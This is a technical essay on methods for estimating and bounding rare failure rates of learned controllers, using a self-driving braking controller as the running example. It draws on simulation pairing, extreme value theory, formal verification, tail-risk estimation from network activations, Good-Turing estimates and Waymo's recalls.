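In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this with cars at NVIDIA. They paired 138 real drives through intersections with simulated reconstructions of the same scenes and added 781 drives in simulation only. The real and simulated values for the closest distance to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995, and the estimate of the average distance was as precise as one from 807 real drives. For a four-legged robot that had to walk at commanded speeds, the correlation was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs reduced the variance by 0.3%. A network trained to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command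 raised the correlation to 0.62. But training it used up 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance fell by only about 6%.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) tested a robot arm that picked up and moved objects, using 60 pairs of real and simulated trials per experiment. For one learned controller, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, and the method saved over 25% of the real trials. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved over 20%. Without the hardest starting position, the second controller succeeded more often, but the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method no longer saved any real trials. Apparently the simulator could distinguish the hard position from the easy ones, but could not predict which of the easy attempts would fail. This is discouraging for estimating tail risk,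 because nearly all the situations a good controller encounters are easy ones.

The statistical guarantee also assumes that the paired and extra runs come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues took their real objects from a collection of about 120, mostly toy kitchen items, and the extra simulated objects from a digital library, so the assumption holds only approximately. Newer work, such as *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), builds the simulated scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs. This may improve the correlation, but the distributions still need to match.

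Badithela and colleagues found that, with small samples, confidence intervals from control variates could contain the true average less often than claimed, and that adding simulated runs could make this worse. The usual calculation estimates the variance from the paired real and simulated runs, so if none of the real runs fails, the estimated variance is zero and the interval has no width.

Luo and colleagues say that their method covers average performance, and they leave tail measures such as CVaR to future work. The obstacle for rare failures is the number of paired real and simulated encounters required. Suppose 1,000 braking encounters end the same way in reality and in the simulator. By the rule of three, the two could still disagree in up to 0.3% of encounters, which is 300 times the target of 1 in 100,000. Reaching the target would take 300,000 pairs without a disagreement, so the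 maker would need as many real encounters as for a direct test.

Pairs are more useful in conditions the maker already knows to be dangerous. In this example, low sun affects 1 in 500 encounters on the road. A thousand matching pairs in low sun, perhaps collected on a test track with a foam car, would put an upper limit of 0.3% on the disagreement rate in those conditions, or 6 in a million encounters overall. They would provide no evidence about the other 99.8% of encounters.

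### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than collisions, and a fleet can record them on real roads without a simulator. Extreme value theory uses them to estimate how often something worse will happen. Hydrologists and financial analysts use the same theory for floods and market crashes. Let X be a measure of danger that rises as an encounter gets worse, and u a high threshold. For many distributions, the part beyond u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

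P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ determines how far a typical case goes beyond the threshold, and the shape ξ determines how quickly cases become rarer as they get more extreme. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a finite value.

Suppose 1% of the braking controller's encounters have a time to collision below 1 second, and the fitted scale is 0.3 seconds. At a collision, the time to collision is zero, which is 1 second below the threshold, so y is 1.

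| Shape ξ | Estimated collision probability |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.00004 |
| 0 | 0.00036 |
| 0.2 | 0.00078 |

The estimates for shapes of −0.2 and 0.2 differ by a factor of 19, and at −0.3 the formula gives a collision probability of zero. This much uncertainty is realistic, because if the true shape is 0, the 100 close calls the fleet has in two and a half weeks of driving determine it only to within about 0.2. A year's 2,080 close calls would narrow that to about 0.04. But by then a fleet with a collision probability of 0.00036 would have had about 75 collisions, so the maker could estimate the probability by counting them.

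Earlier studies estimated crashes by multiplying the number of near misses by a fixed ratio of crashes to near misses. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) points out that extreme value theory needs neither this ratio nor any crash records. The theory does assume that behaviour changes smoothly enough to extrapolate from observed events to unobserved ones. That is plausible for a controller that sometimes brakes a little late, but one that fails to detect an unlit trailer may not brake at all, and a curve fitted to late braking would not account for those collisions.

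*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) compares such extrapolations with police crash records from five junctions in Leeds. The researchers simulated a rush hour at each junction five times, using a model of human driving trained on over 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They fitted the curve to the near misses in each run and averaged the five predictions. For all five junctions, the average prediction fell within the 95% interval for the real crash rate.

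That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the five junctions had only 17 crashes among them in three years, which makes the intervals wide. For the junction with a single crash, the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.86 crashes a year. A guess of 1.2 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals, with about the same average error. But choosing that number would have required crash data, and the method got roughly the right order of magnitude without any.

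The estimates were also unstable. At one junction, the fitted shape parameter ranged from −0.42 to −0.04 across repeats of the same simulated hour. Combining the near misses from all five repeats before fitting should have helped, but only three of the five predictions then fell within their intervals, and one dropped from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01. Liu and colleagues also treated every hour of the year as rush hour. This should have made an accurate method predict too many crashes, so the apparent agreement may hide an underestimate.

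### Simulated drivers

A traffic simulator needs models of the other cars' drivers, and the rare mistakes these simulated drivers make affect how often dangerous encounters occur. When Liu and colleagues counted simulated crashes directly, three of the Leeds junctions had none. The other two had the equivalent of 1,752 and 47,304 a year, compared with fewer than 3 in reality. They think the likely cause is that the driver model's training data contained few or no crashes. They also tried two conventional models, in which drivers follow fixed rules. With default settings, these produced no crashes and no usable predictions from near misses.

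Many driver models add random noise from a normal distribution to each car's acceleration. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, argue that this misses the long tail of real behaviour. They trained networks on recorded driving to predict the mean and standard deviation of a car's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, then compared the predictions with what the car did. Deviations of more than five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common as a normal distribution implies. They propose a power law instead:

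P(|deviation| > x) = (1 + x/a)^(1/k), with a > 0 and k < 0

This power law is the generalized Pareto formula in different notation, with shape −k and scale −ak. With normal noise, the simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. With the power law, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, close to a real-world rate of about 2.

Chen and colleagues are probably right that normal noise makes simulated drivers too safe, but their figures support the power law less than they claim. A normal distribution puts about 6 values in 10 million beyond five standard deviations, so 71,000 times as many would be about 4% of all accelerations. No distribution can have a larger share of its values that far from the mean, yet the reported ratio for one dataset implies 30%. The network must therefore have predicted too small a standard deviation for that dataset, and a wider normal distribution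 would have accounted for part of the excess.

The match with real crash rates is also based on very few crashes. The reported test statistic implies about 4 simulated crashes in 1.3 million miles, which is consistent with any rate from 0.8 to 8 per million miles. The simulated drivers learned from German motorway data, while the real rate comes from US statistics. The tail's fitted shape parameter ranges from 0.015, which is almost exponential, to 0.81, which implies infinite variance, although Chen and colleagues describe the tail as nearly identical across datasets.

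A simulator could match the overall crash rate even if its crashes have different causes from real ones. The simulation draws new noise every 0.2 seconds, whereas a distracted driver may stay distracted for several seconds. The braking controller could therefore be tested against cars that brake differently from those it will meet on the road. According to Chen and colleagues, an earlier learned simulator by Yan and colleagues (2023) produced realistic collision rates only after a correction of several orders of magnitude.

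Some newer simulators, called video world models, generate camera images in response to the robot's actions. Badithela and colleagues see them as a promising way to set up new scenes quickly from text or pictures, but warn that they still hallucinate and have trouble reproducing real-world dynamics. Even occasional hallucinations would be a serious problem for estimating rare failures. If a generated trailer vanished for a few frames in 1 in 1,000 runs, this error would occur 100 times as often as the collisions the braking target allows.

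## Bounding failure by analysing the controller

All the estimates so far depend on running the controller, on the road or in a simulator, so they can miss a failure that occurs only in encounters nobody tested. A neural network is a long formula, so if engineers can also write equations for the car and its surroundings, they can try to prove that no encounter of a given kind ends in a collision, or that only a small share do. Such a proof covers untested encounters too, as long as the equations are right.

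### Following a set of states

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states, such as every gap between 20 and 25 metres combined with every closing speed up to 5 metres per second. A program works out every command the network could give in those states, then every state the car could be in one time step later, and repeats this for a chosen number of steps. If none of the resulting sets contains a collision, the car cannot crash from any of the starting states within that number of steps.

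The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so most tools replace each one with a simpler set that contains it, such as a box. The analysis still can't miss a real collision, but it can report collisions that would never happen.

A tiny example shows how fast the error can grow. Let x be the actual gap minus the desired gap, in metres. A network with two neurons, h₁ and h₂, gives a command u that closes the gap when u is positive:

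h₁ = max(x, 0), h₂ = max(−x, 0), u = h₁ − h₂

next x = x − 0.5u

This network computes u = x in a roundabout way, so the gap error halves at every step. A program that stores only the range of each quantity can't detect this. If x is between −1 and 1, each neuron is between 0 and 1, so u is between −1 and 1, and the program calculates that the next x could be anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5. But x could reach −1.5 only if the controller shrank a gap that was already too small, which this controller never does.

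Better tools also record roughly how each neuron depends on x. Here, h₁ lies between x/2 and x/2 + 0.5, and h₂ has similar bounds. Together, these bounds imply that u is within 0.5 of x, so the next x is between −0.75 and 0.75.

| Steps | True largest gap error (m) | Limit with linear relations (m) | Limit with ranges only (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 7.6 |
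| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 58 |

If the desired gap is 6 metres, the cruder program reports a possible collision after five steps, even though the real error is at most 3 centimetres.

Exact methods avoid this by treating each combination of active and inactive neurons as a separate case, within which the network is linear. The example has only two cases, but a network with 300 neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Exact tools rule out large groups of cases at once, but they can still take a very long time. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) distinguishes exact methods from bound propagation, which the table illustrates, and from methods based on convex optimisation.

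### The aircraft test case

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid other aircraft. An early prototype looked up its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which researchers compressed into 45 neural networks with 300 neurons each. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues used an exact tool called Reluplex to prove several properties of these networks, such as which advice they would never give when the other aircraft was in a certain region. One proof took about two days. The best tools now solve nearly all of the standard ACAS Xu problems in under two minutes each.

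Most of those questions are about a single piece of advice, whereas a collision results from a series of them. Bak and Tran analysed the closed loop in 2022 and found cases in which the aircraft collided. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flew in a straight line, so the advice itself caused the collisions. Proofs about single decisions are therefore weak evidence that the whole system is safe.

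Closed-loop tools also handle much smaller networks than tools that check single decisions. Competition problems for single decisions include an image classifier with more than 100 million parameters, although each proof covers only tiny changes to one image. In one standard closed-loop problem, similar to the braking example, a car follows another car. The network has 100 neurons, and the tool has to track the system for 50 steps, or five seconds. Other standard closed-loop problems typically have up to a few hundred neurons, at most about a dozen state variables and a few dozen steps. A braking controller that reads only distance and speed could fit within those limits, but one that reads camera images could not.

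### Barrier certificates

Reachability analysis needs a limit on every disturbance. For example, a proof might assume that the road's slope stays within a set limit and that the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared. If the chance that any such assumption fails is at most δ per step, the chance of a collision in T steps is at most Tδ. For a 100-step encounter and a target of 1 in 100,000, δ must be no more than 1 in 10 million. Wang and Nakahira (2023), in *A Generalizable Physics-informed Learning Framework for Risk Probability Estimation*, warn that adding up risks step by step is very conservative because it ignores how one step affects the next.

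A stochastic barrier certificate deals with random disturbances directly. It is a function B of the state that works like a danger score and meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 in every state
- B(x) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state
- E[ B(next x) ] ≤ B(x) + c in every safe state

The last condition says that the score may rise by at most c per step on average. If the system starts at x₀, then

P(reach an unsafe state within T steps) ≤ B(x₀) + cT

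If each run stops as soon as it reaches an unsafe state, the average score across runs starts at B(x₀) and rises by at most c per step, so after T steps it is at most B(x₀) + cT. Every failed run has a score of at least 1 and no run has a negative score, so the share of runs that fail can't exceed the average score and is also at most B(x₀) + cT.

Suppose the braking controller's certificate has a B(x₀) of 1 in a million and a c of 1 in 10 million. Over 100 steps, the bound is 1 in a million plus 10 in a million, or 1.1 in 100,000, which is slightly above the target. Nearly all of the bound comes from c, so the maker could meet the target by reducing c by 10%, or by showing that an encounter never lasts more than 90 steps.

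The bound can be far above the true probability, depending on the choice of B. If each step of the two-neuron example has random noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and a collision is a gap error of −6 metres, the certificate B(x) = x²/36 has a c of 0.00028. The bound for a car that starts with no gap error is then 2.8% over 100 steps. If the noise is normally distributed, a collision has practically no chance of happening, because the gap error would have to be 52 standard deviations from its average. The certificate B(x) = exp(25(x² − 36)) gives a bound below 1 in 10³⁰⁰, but it requires normal noise, whereas the first certificate holds for any noise with an average of zero and the same standard deviation. A very low bound can therefore depend on an assumption about the tail of the noise that is as hard to check as the failure rate itself.

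Engineers usually find certificates by choosing a type of function, such as a polynomial or a small neural network, and fitting its parameters. They must then prove that the certificate's conditions hold in every state, because checking only sampled states could miss the rare ones that matter. For a learned controller, this proof uses the same kinds of tools as reachability analysis and is limited to problems of similar size.

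Wang and Nakahira try to calculate the probability itself instead of a bound. For a system with continuous random noise, the probability F of staying safe for a time T, starting from state x, satisfies a differential equation similar to the one for heat spreading through a moving fluid:

∂F/∂T = f(x) ∂F/∂x + ½σ² ∂²F/∂x²

f is the system's average motion and σ is the size of the noise. They train a neural network both to satisfy this equation and to match simulated runs from part of the state space, so that it also gives sensible answers elsewhere. In a one-dimensional test, on the chance of returning to safety from an unsafe state, the average error was 0.003, compared with 0.092 for ordinary curve fitting. That is impressive for a general map of risk, but 0.003 is 300 times the braking target.

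### When only the average and spread are known

Kishida's method requires only the mean and covariance of the network's inputs, not their full distribution. It bounds the conditional value at risk (CVaR) under the worst distribution with that mean and covariance.

The proof relies on simple facts about each neuron. If a neuron computes max(z, 0), its output is never below 0 or z, and it always equals one of the two. These facts can be written as quadratic inequalities. Semidefinite programming, a standard optimisation method, searches for a weighted combination of these inequalities that, together with the mean and covariance, implies the safety requirement.

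Allowing every distribution has a high price. For n inputs, let D² be the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. Over the worst fraction ε of cases, Kishida gives

worst-case CVaR_ε(D²) = n/ε

With one input and an ε of 1 in 100,000, this is 100,000, which corresponds to a distance of about 316 standard deviations. In a normal distribution, the highest 1 in 100,000 values average only about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. The worst-case distribution is odd, with the input equal to its mean in all but 1 in 100,000 cases and about 316 standard deviations away in the rest.

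If the braking controller's distance sensor has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the proof has to allow for an error of almost 32 metres, compared with 45 centimetres if errors are normally distributed. At a following distance of 25 metres, no controller that relies on this sensor could pass. The assumption is more realistic than these figures suggest, because a sensor that is nearly always accurate but very occasionally misses the car ahead has an error distribution close to this one, and the standard deviation doesn't reveal those misses.

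The bound is much tighter if the engineer also knows that the fourth moment, the average fourth power of the error, is no larger than for a normal distribution with the same variance. The chance of an error beyond 23 standard deviations is then at most 1 in 100,000. But rare, large errors contribute heavily to the fourth moment, so a sample without any will underestimate it.

For inputs within an ellipsoid, Kishida proves that the limits match those from an earlier method based on Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often a value can be far from its mean. But the new method also covers other shapes and requirements. The tests so far have been small. The closed-loop example covered one step of a system with two state variables and a network with three hidden neurons, and the smallest ε was 0.1.

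A second test used a network that recognises handwritten digits, with an ε of 0.2. Kishida generated inputs from several distributions with the same mean and covariance as images of the digit 6. The network classified all the normally distributed inputs correctly but misclassified 5.7% of those from a heavy-tailed t-distribution. So two distributions with the same mean and covariance aren't always equally safe, even at a risk level 20,000 times looser than the braking target. Kishida recommends checking the CVaR on separate data at the chosen ε, but at an ε of 1 in 100,000 that would take millions of samples.

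### Estimating failure from a network's activations

In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI systems, proposes a way to estimate tail probabilities without a proof or an example of failure. The approach starts from the premise that some failures are too rare for any search to find, but the network's internal structure may still show how they could happen.

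The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the failure has a probability of 1 in 10¹⁸. Finding one failure by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them. For the braking controller, the conditions might be that the camera misses the car ahead, the radar misses it too, and the tracking software has lost it. Multiplying is only valid if the conditions are independent, and heavy rain could cause all three at once. Butler and Finelli objected to multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs for the same reason.

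One can apply the idea to a whole network by modelling the distribution of its activations (the numbers its neurons produce) one layer at a time. The simplest version calculates each layer's mean and covariance from those of the previous layer, then estimates the failure probability from those of the last layer. The Alignment Research Center itself considers this approach fundamentally flawed. In one of its counterexamples, a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and checks whether the two answers match. They always do, but the layer-by-layer model treats them as independent coin flips and puts the chance of a match at 50%.

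In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran the first comparison with other methods. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text. Each method had to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word) when the true probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times for each kind of text, but gave each method only 65,536 runs.

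Their main activation method splits each recorded activation into a part that makes the target token more likely and a remainder, then pairs every part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 recorded activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than two forms of importance sampling, which search for inputs that produce the token.

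The comparison made all the methods look better than they would in real use. Many estimates were zero, which the scoring formula couldn't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They repeated the test without the adjustment and added a new method, which applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of inputs.

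Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's activation method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The new method was closer to the truth on average but more erratic from token to token, and some of its estimates were far too low because the assumed distribution of activations had the wrong tails. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method was best for the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Wu and Hilton's method for the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's method did better. Someone approving a braking controller would probably choose the heavier penalty.

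The Alignment Research Center has since turned to simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies basic, untrained networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The method tracks the mean and covariance of each layer's activations, along with higher-order terms that measure how far their distribution is from normal. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the computation.

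The advantage was greater for rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method can sometimes use about as much computation as N sampling runs to estimate a probability 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%. For the braking target, that would mean the computation of 1,000 runs, which would most likely contain no collisions. But a braking controller has trained weights, and training creates the kind of structure that the method doesn't track. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's returning executive director gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include explaining trained models automatically.

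Even if the method worked for trained networks, it would produce an estimate, not a bound. A barrier certificate can give a bound too loose to be useful, but the true failure probability can't exceed it if the certificate's assumptions hold, whereas an activation estimate can be too low without any sign of it. There is still a good case for the research, because some failures can't be found by any practical search. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Finding an input that produces a particular output is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that output is easy because the function behaves as if it were random.

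### The problem of camera images

All these methods need a mathematical description of the controller's inputs. This is manageable for distance and speed, but a camera image with a million pixels has 3 million colour values, and nobody can write down which combinations show an unlit trailer in low sun. Engineers can prove that a network's answer stays the same if every pixel changes by at most 1%, but rain on the lens or a low sun changes an image in quite different ways. The difficulty of describing such inputs is a strong objection to verifying learned controllers, and the main one.

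One approach is to use a second network, a generative model, to describe the images. It learns to turn a few numbers, such as the car's position and some that control lighting and background, into a realistic picture. Connecting it to the controller creates a larger network whose only inputs are those numbers, few enough for a verification tool to handle. Katz, Corso and colleagues did this in 2021 for a network that uses camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft. Wu and Hilton suggest something similar for language models, using a separate model to define the distribution of inputs.

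The proof covers only images that the generative model can produce. If the model's training images contained no unlit trailers, it probably won't generate any, so the proof won't cover them. The model also has to be small to keep the analysis feasible, which limits how realistic its images are.

The other approach is to leave the images out of the proof. Engineers treat the camera and the network that interprets its images as a single sensor that measures the distance to the car ahead with some error. They prove that the rest of the controller is safe as long as the error stays below a limit, say 1 metre, and measure how often the error exceeds that limit on real roads. The chance of a collision during an encounter is then at most the chance that the error exceeds the limit during that encounter, plus any chance of failure that the proof does not rule out.

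If the maker divides the braking target equally between the two, each gets 1 in 200,000. With the same B(x₀) as before, c must fall from 1 in 10 million to 0.4 in 10 million. By the rule of three, testing the perception part requires 600,000 recorded encounters without an error above the limit, twice as many as a direct road test of the whole controller would require.

However, human-driven cars can record these encounters, as they can road conditions, and the maker can reuse the recordings to test each new perception network. A new version of the braking software needs only a new proof, unless it changes the distances and angles from which the camera sees the car ahead. The recordings need an accurate measurement of the distance, for example from a laser scanner. If the scanner's beam passes above the same low trailer that the camera misses, the recording will show no error.

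## Failures that nobody listed in advance

A failure rate that comes from a simulator or a proof covers only the conditions that someone thought to include. The true rate has two parts:

P(fail) = Σ P(k) × P(fail | k) + P(unlisted) × P(fail | unlisted)

The sum runs over every listed kind of encounter, k, and leaves out the second part. Suppose the braking controller never fails in any listed kind of encounter, but 1 encounter in 100 is of an unlisted kind. If 1 in 1,000 of those ends in a collision, the overall rate is 1 in 100,000, which uses up the whole target.

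A surprise is an encounter of a kind that nobody listed in advance. If 1 in 100 encounters is a surprise, each car averages one every 100,000 miles, and the fleet averages 40 a week. Engineers can record the surprises and prepare the controller for each kind, but how much that helps depends on how many kinds there are.

### Ten kinds of surprise or a hundred thousand

Koopman (2018) compares two hypothetical scenarios. In both, cars drive a billion test miles and have an unsafe surprise every million miles. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, testers see each about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, testers see only 1% of them, and fixing those extends the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

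The braking fleet has about 30 surprises in 3 million miles, which it drives in five days. If there are K equally common kinds of surprise, the chance that a particular kind has not appeared after n surprises is about e^(−n/K). This is also the share of the risk that remains after the maker has fixed every kind seen so far.

| | 10 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 1 million | 10 billion |
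| Kinds seen in 3 million miles | 9 or 10 | about 30 |
| Risk removed by fixing them | 95% | 0.03% |
| Miles between surprises afterwards | 2 million | 100,030 |
| Driving needed to halve the risk | about a day | 33 years |

Before any repairs, the fleet has the same number of surprises in both worlds, so the rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

Some kinds of surprise are more common than others, so early progress can be misleading. If half the surprises come from 10 kinds and half from 100,000, repairs cut the rate of surprises by nearly half within 10 million miles, but by only another half a percentage point over the following year. Engineers who extrapolated from the first few weeks would be far too optimistic, as with the debugging curves that Butler and Finelli rejected. Koopman calls this limit the heavy-tail ceiling, where the tail consists of many rare kinds of event rather than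 very large losses. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* warns that the ceiling could prevent a simple process of driving, failing and fixing from ever reaching acceptable safety.

In 2018, Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on a slide. He has since become more confident, and in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* he expects that developers will not solve the heavy-tail problem by training in the foreseeable future.

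### Estimating what is missing

Repeats are the best clue to how many kinds of surprise a fleet faces. With 10 kinds, at least one of the first 11 surprises must repeat an earlier one. With 100,000 equally common kinds, there is a 99.6% chance that all 30 surprises are different. If all 30 are different, there are unlikely to be fewer than about 150 equally common kinds, though there could be far fewer than 100,000.

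Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a similar problem during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published the solution in 1953. If N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n events, the Good-Turing estimate is

P(next event is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / n

We can see why this works by taking each event out of the record in turn and pretending that it comes next. It is new only if no other event in the record is of the same kind, which is true of N₁ of the n events. The kinds don't have to be equally common.

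Suppose the braking fleet's 30 surprises include 9 cases of blinding spray from a lorry, 7 of a load sticking out behind a vehicle, 5 of a vehicle reversing towards the car and 3 of dead brake lights. The other 6 are each the only one of its kind. The chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is about 6/30, or 20%, with a typical error of 7 percentage points. If the maker fixes these ten kinds, surprises should come about once in 500,000 miles instead of once in 100,000. The formula would give about 5% on average in the world with 10 equally common kinds and almost 100% in the world with 100,000, both close to the true values.

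The estimate assumes that surprises are independent and that their mix stays the same, so it would not apply after a move to a snowy city. It also assumes that someone notices every surprise. If a car narrowly misses a low trailer that its sensors never detected, the event may not enter the record.

The estimate also depends on how the maker sorts the surprises into kinds. Grouping the six one-offs together as "strange objects" would reduce both N₁ and the estimate to zero. A sensible rule is to count two surprises as the same kind only if one repair would fix both.

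A bigger difficulty is that the estimate covers only how often new kinds of surprise occur, not how often they cause harm. If none of the 30 surprises ended in a collision, the rule of three still allows up to a tenth of such surprises to end in one. New kinds occur in 1 in 500 encounters, so they could cause up to 20 collisions per 100,000 encounters. Showing that at most 1 surprise in 1,000 ends in a collision would take 3,000 surprises without a collision, or 300 million miles of driving, the same distance as the direct road test. Good-Turing can show within days that a list of hazards is far from complete, but it cannot show that the controller meets its target.

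Software testers use the method in fuzzing, where they run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats the pieces of program behaviour that these inputs trigger as species in an ecological survey, and uses the number of species seen only once to estimate the chance that the next input will trigger something new. Many fuzzers favour inputs similar to those that led to earlier discoveries. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that for these fuzzers the standard estimates, which assume a fixed mix of inputs, are much too low. A fleet that keeps adding cities and changing its software breaks the same assumption.

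### Waymo's recalls

Waymo issued five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. Waymo owns the cars, so in a recall it updates their software or restricts where they drive, and reports this to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy at the time of the recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out | New software, installed by 17 November 2025 |
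| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for deep water but didn't stop | Restrictions on driving, with a final remedy to follow |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered construction zones at speed | New software, installed by 29 June |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | No freeway driving, with a software remedy to follow |
| Hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of an officer who had stopped the car | New software, installed by 6 November |

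The flood recall followed a single event. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car on a 40 mph road detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down, but kept going. Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars off faster roads when and where the flood risk was high.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events on freeways. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The report attributes this to software that prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

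The school-bus fault came from a software update, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With this method, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it on.

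All of these hazards were known. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* points out that American freeways have construction zones every day. Waymo's software could detect flood water and stop for school buses. At least some of the failures came from how the software ranked its rules, so a longer list of hazards would not have revealed them.

This fits Koopman's broader definition of an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. An edge case can be a new combination of familiar things, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of things. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* gives the example of a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, any six of which might interact to cause a new problem. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six subsystems from 100.

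Applying Good-Turing to these recalls would give a badly misleading estimate of the chance that the next event is of a new kind. The recalls cover 38 events: the 12 traffic citations in the school-bus report, the 13 construction-zone events, the 11 closed-lane incidents from the autumn, the flood and the hand-signal crash. Two of the five kinds occurred once, so the estimate would be 2/38, or about 5%. But the list omits every surprise that didn't lead to a recall, and one-offs are the most likely to be missing. The events also aren't all independent, since seven cars that enter the same region's construction zones on the same day all run the same software.

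New kinds of failure kept appearing as the fleet grew, as Koopman would predict. But Waymo also began offering freeway rides in November 2025, and new kinds of road bring new problems even if the tail is not heavy. The recalls are good evidence that Waymo's list of failures was incomplete, but not of how many unlisted failures remain.

### When a repair doesn't hold

Waymo's school-bus recall casts doubt on the assumption, made in the comparison of the two worlds, that a repair permanently removes a kind of surprise. In December 2025, Waymo said its software fixes were sufficient and refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district told Education Week (2026) that violations continued after the recall.

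Waymo filed the recall report just over three weeks after finishing the update, so it had little time to see whether the repair worked on the road. It had received the 12 citations in about seven weeks, and at that rate it would have received about five more in the three weeks after the update. Even if it had received none, the true rate could still have been more than half the old one.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which cites the regulator's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The total number of incidents is confidential, and opening an inquiry does not mean NHTSA found that the remedy failed.

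More training data apparently didn't solve the problem either. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman reports that Waymo said it had worked with the Austin district to collect data on the buses' light patterns. According to the headline of a March 2026 Wired article he cites, the district's attempt to help train the cars didn't work. Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning, in which one trained system handles everything from sensor readings to driving decisions, makes bad behaviour hard to remove, though at least one violation had another cause.

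*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes that violation, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Better training might have made the query unnecessary, but correcting the software's priorities would not have prevented the wrong answer. Under the rule that each kind of surprise needs one repair, this was a new kind, even though it looked like the old one to a bystander.

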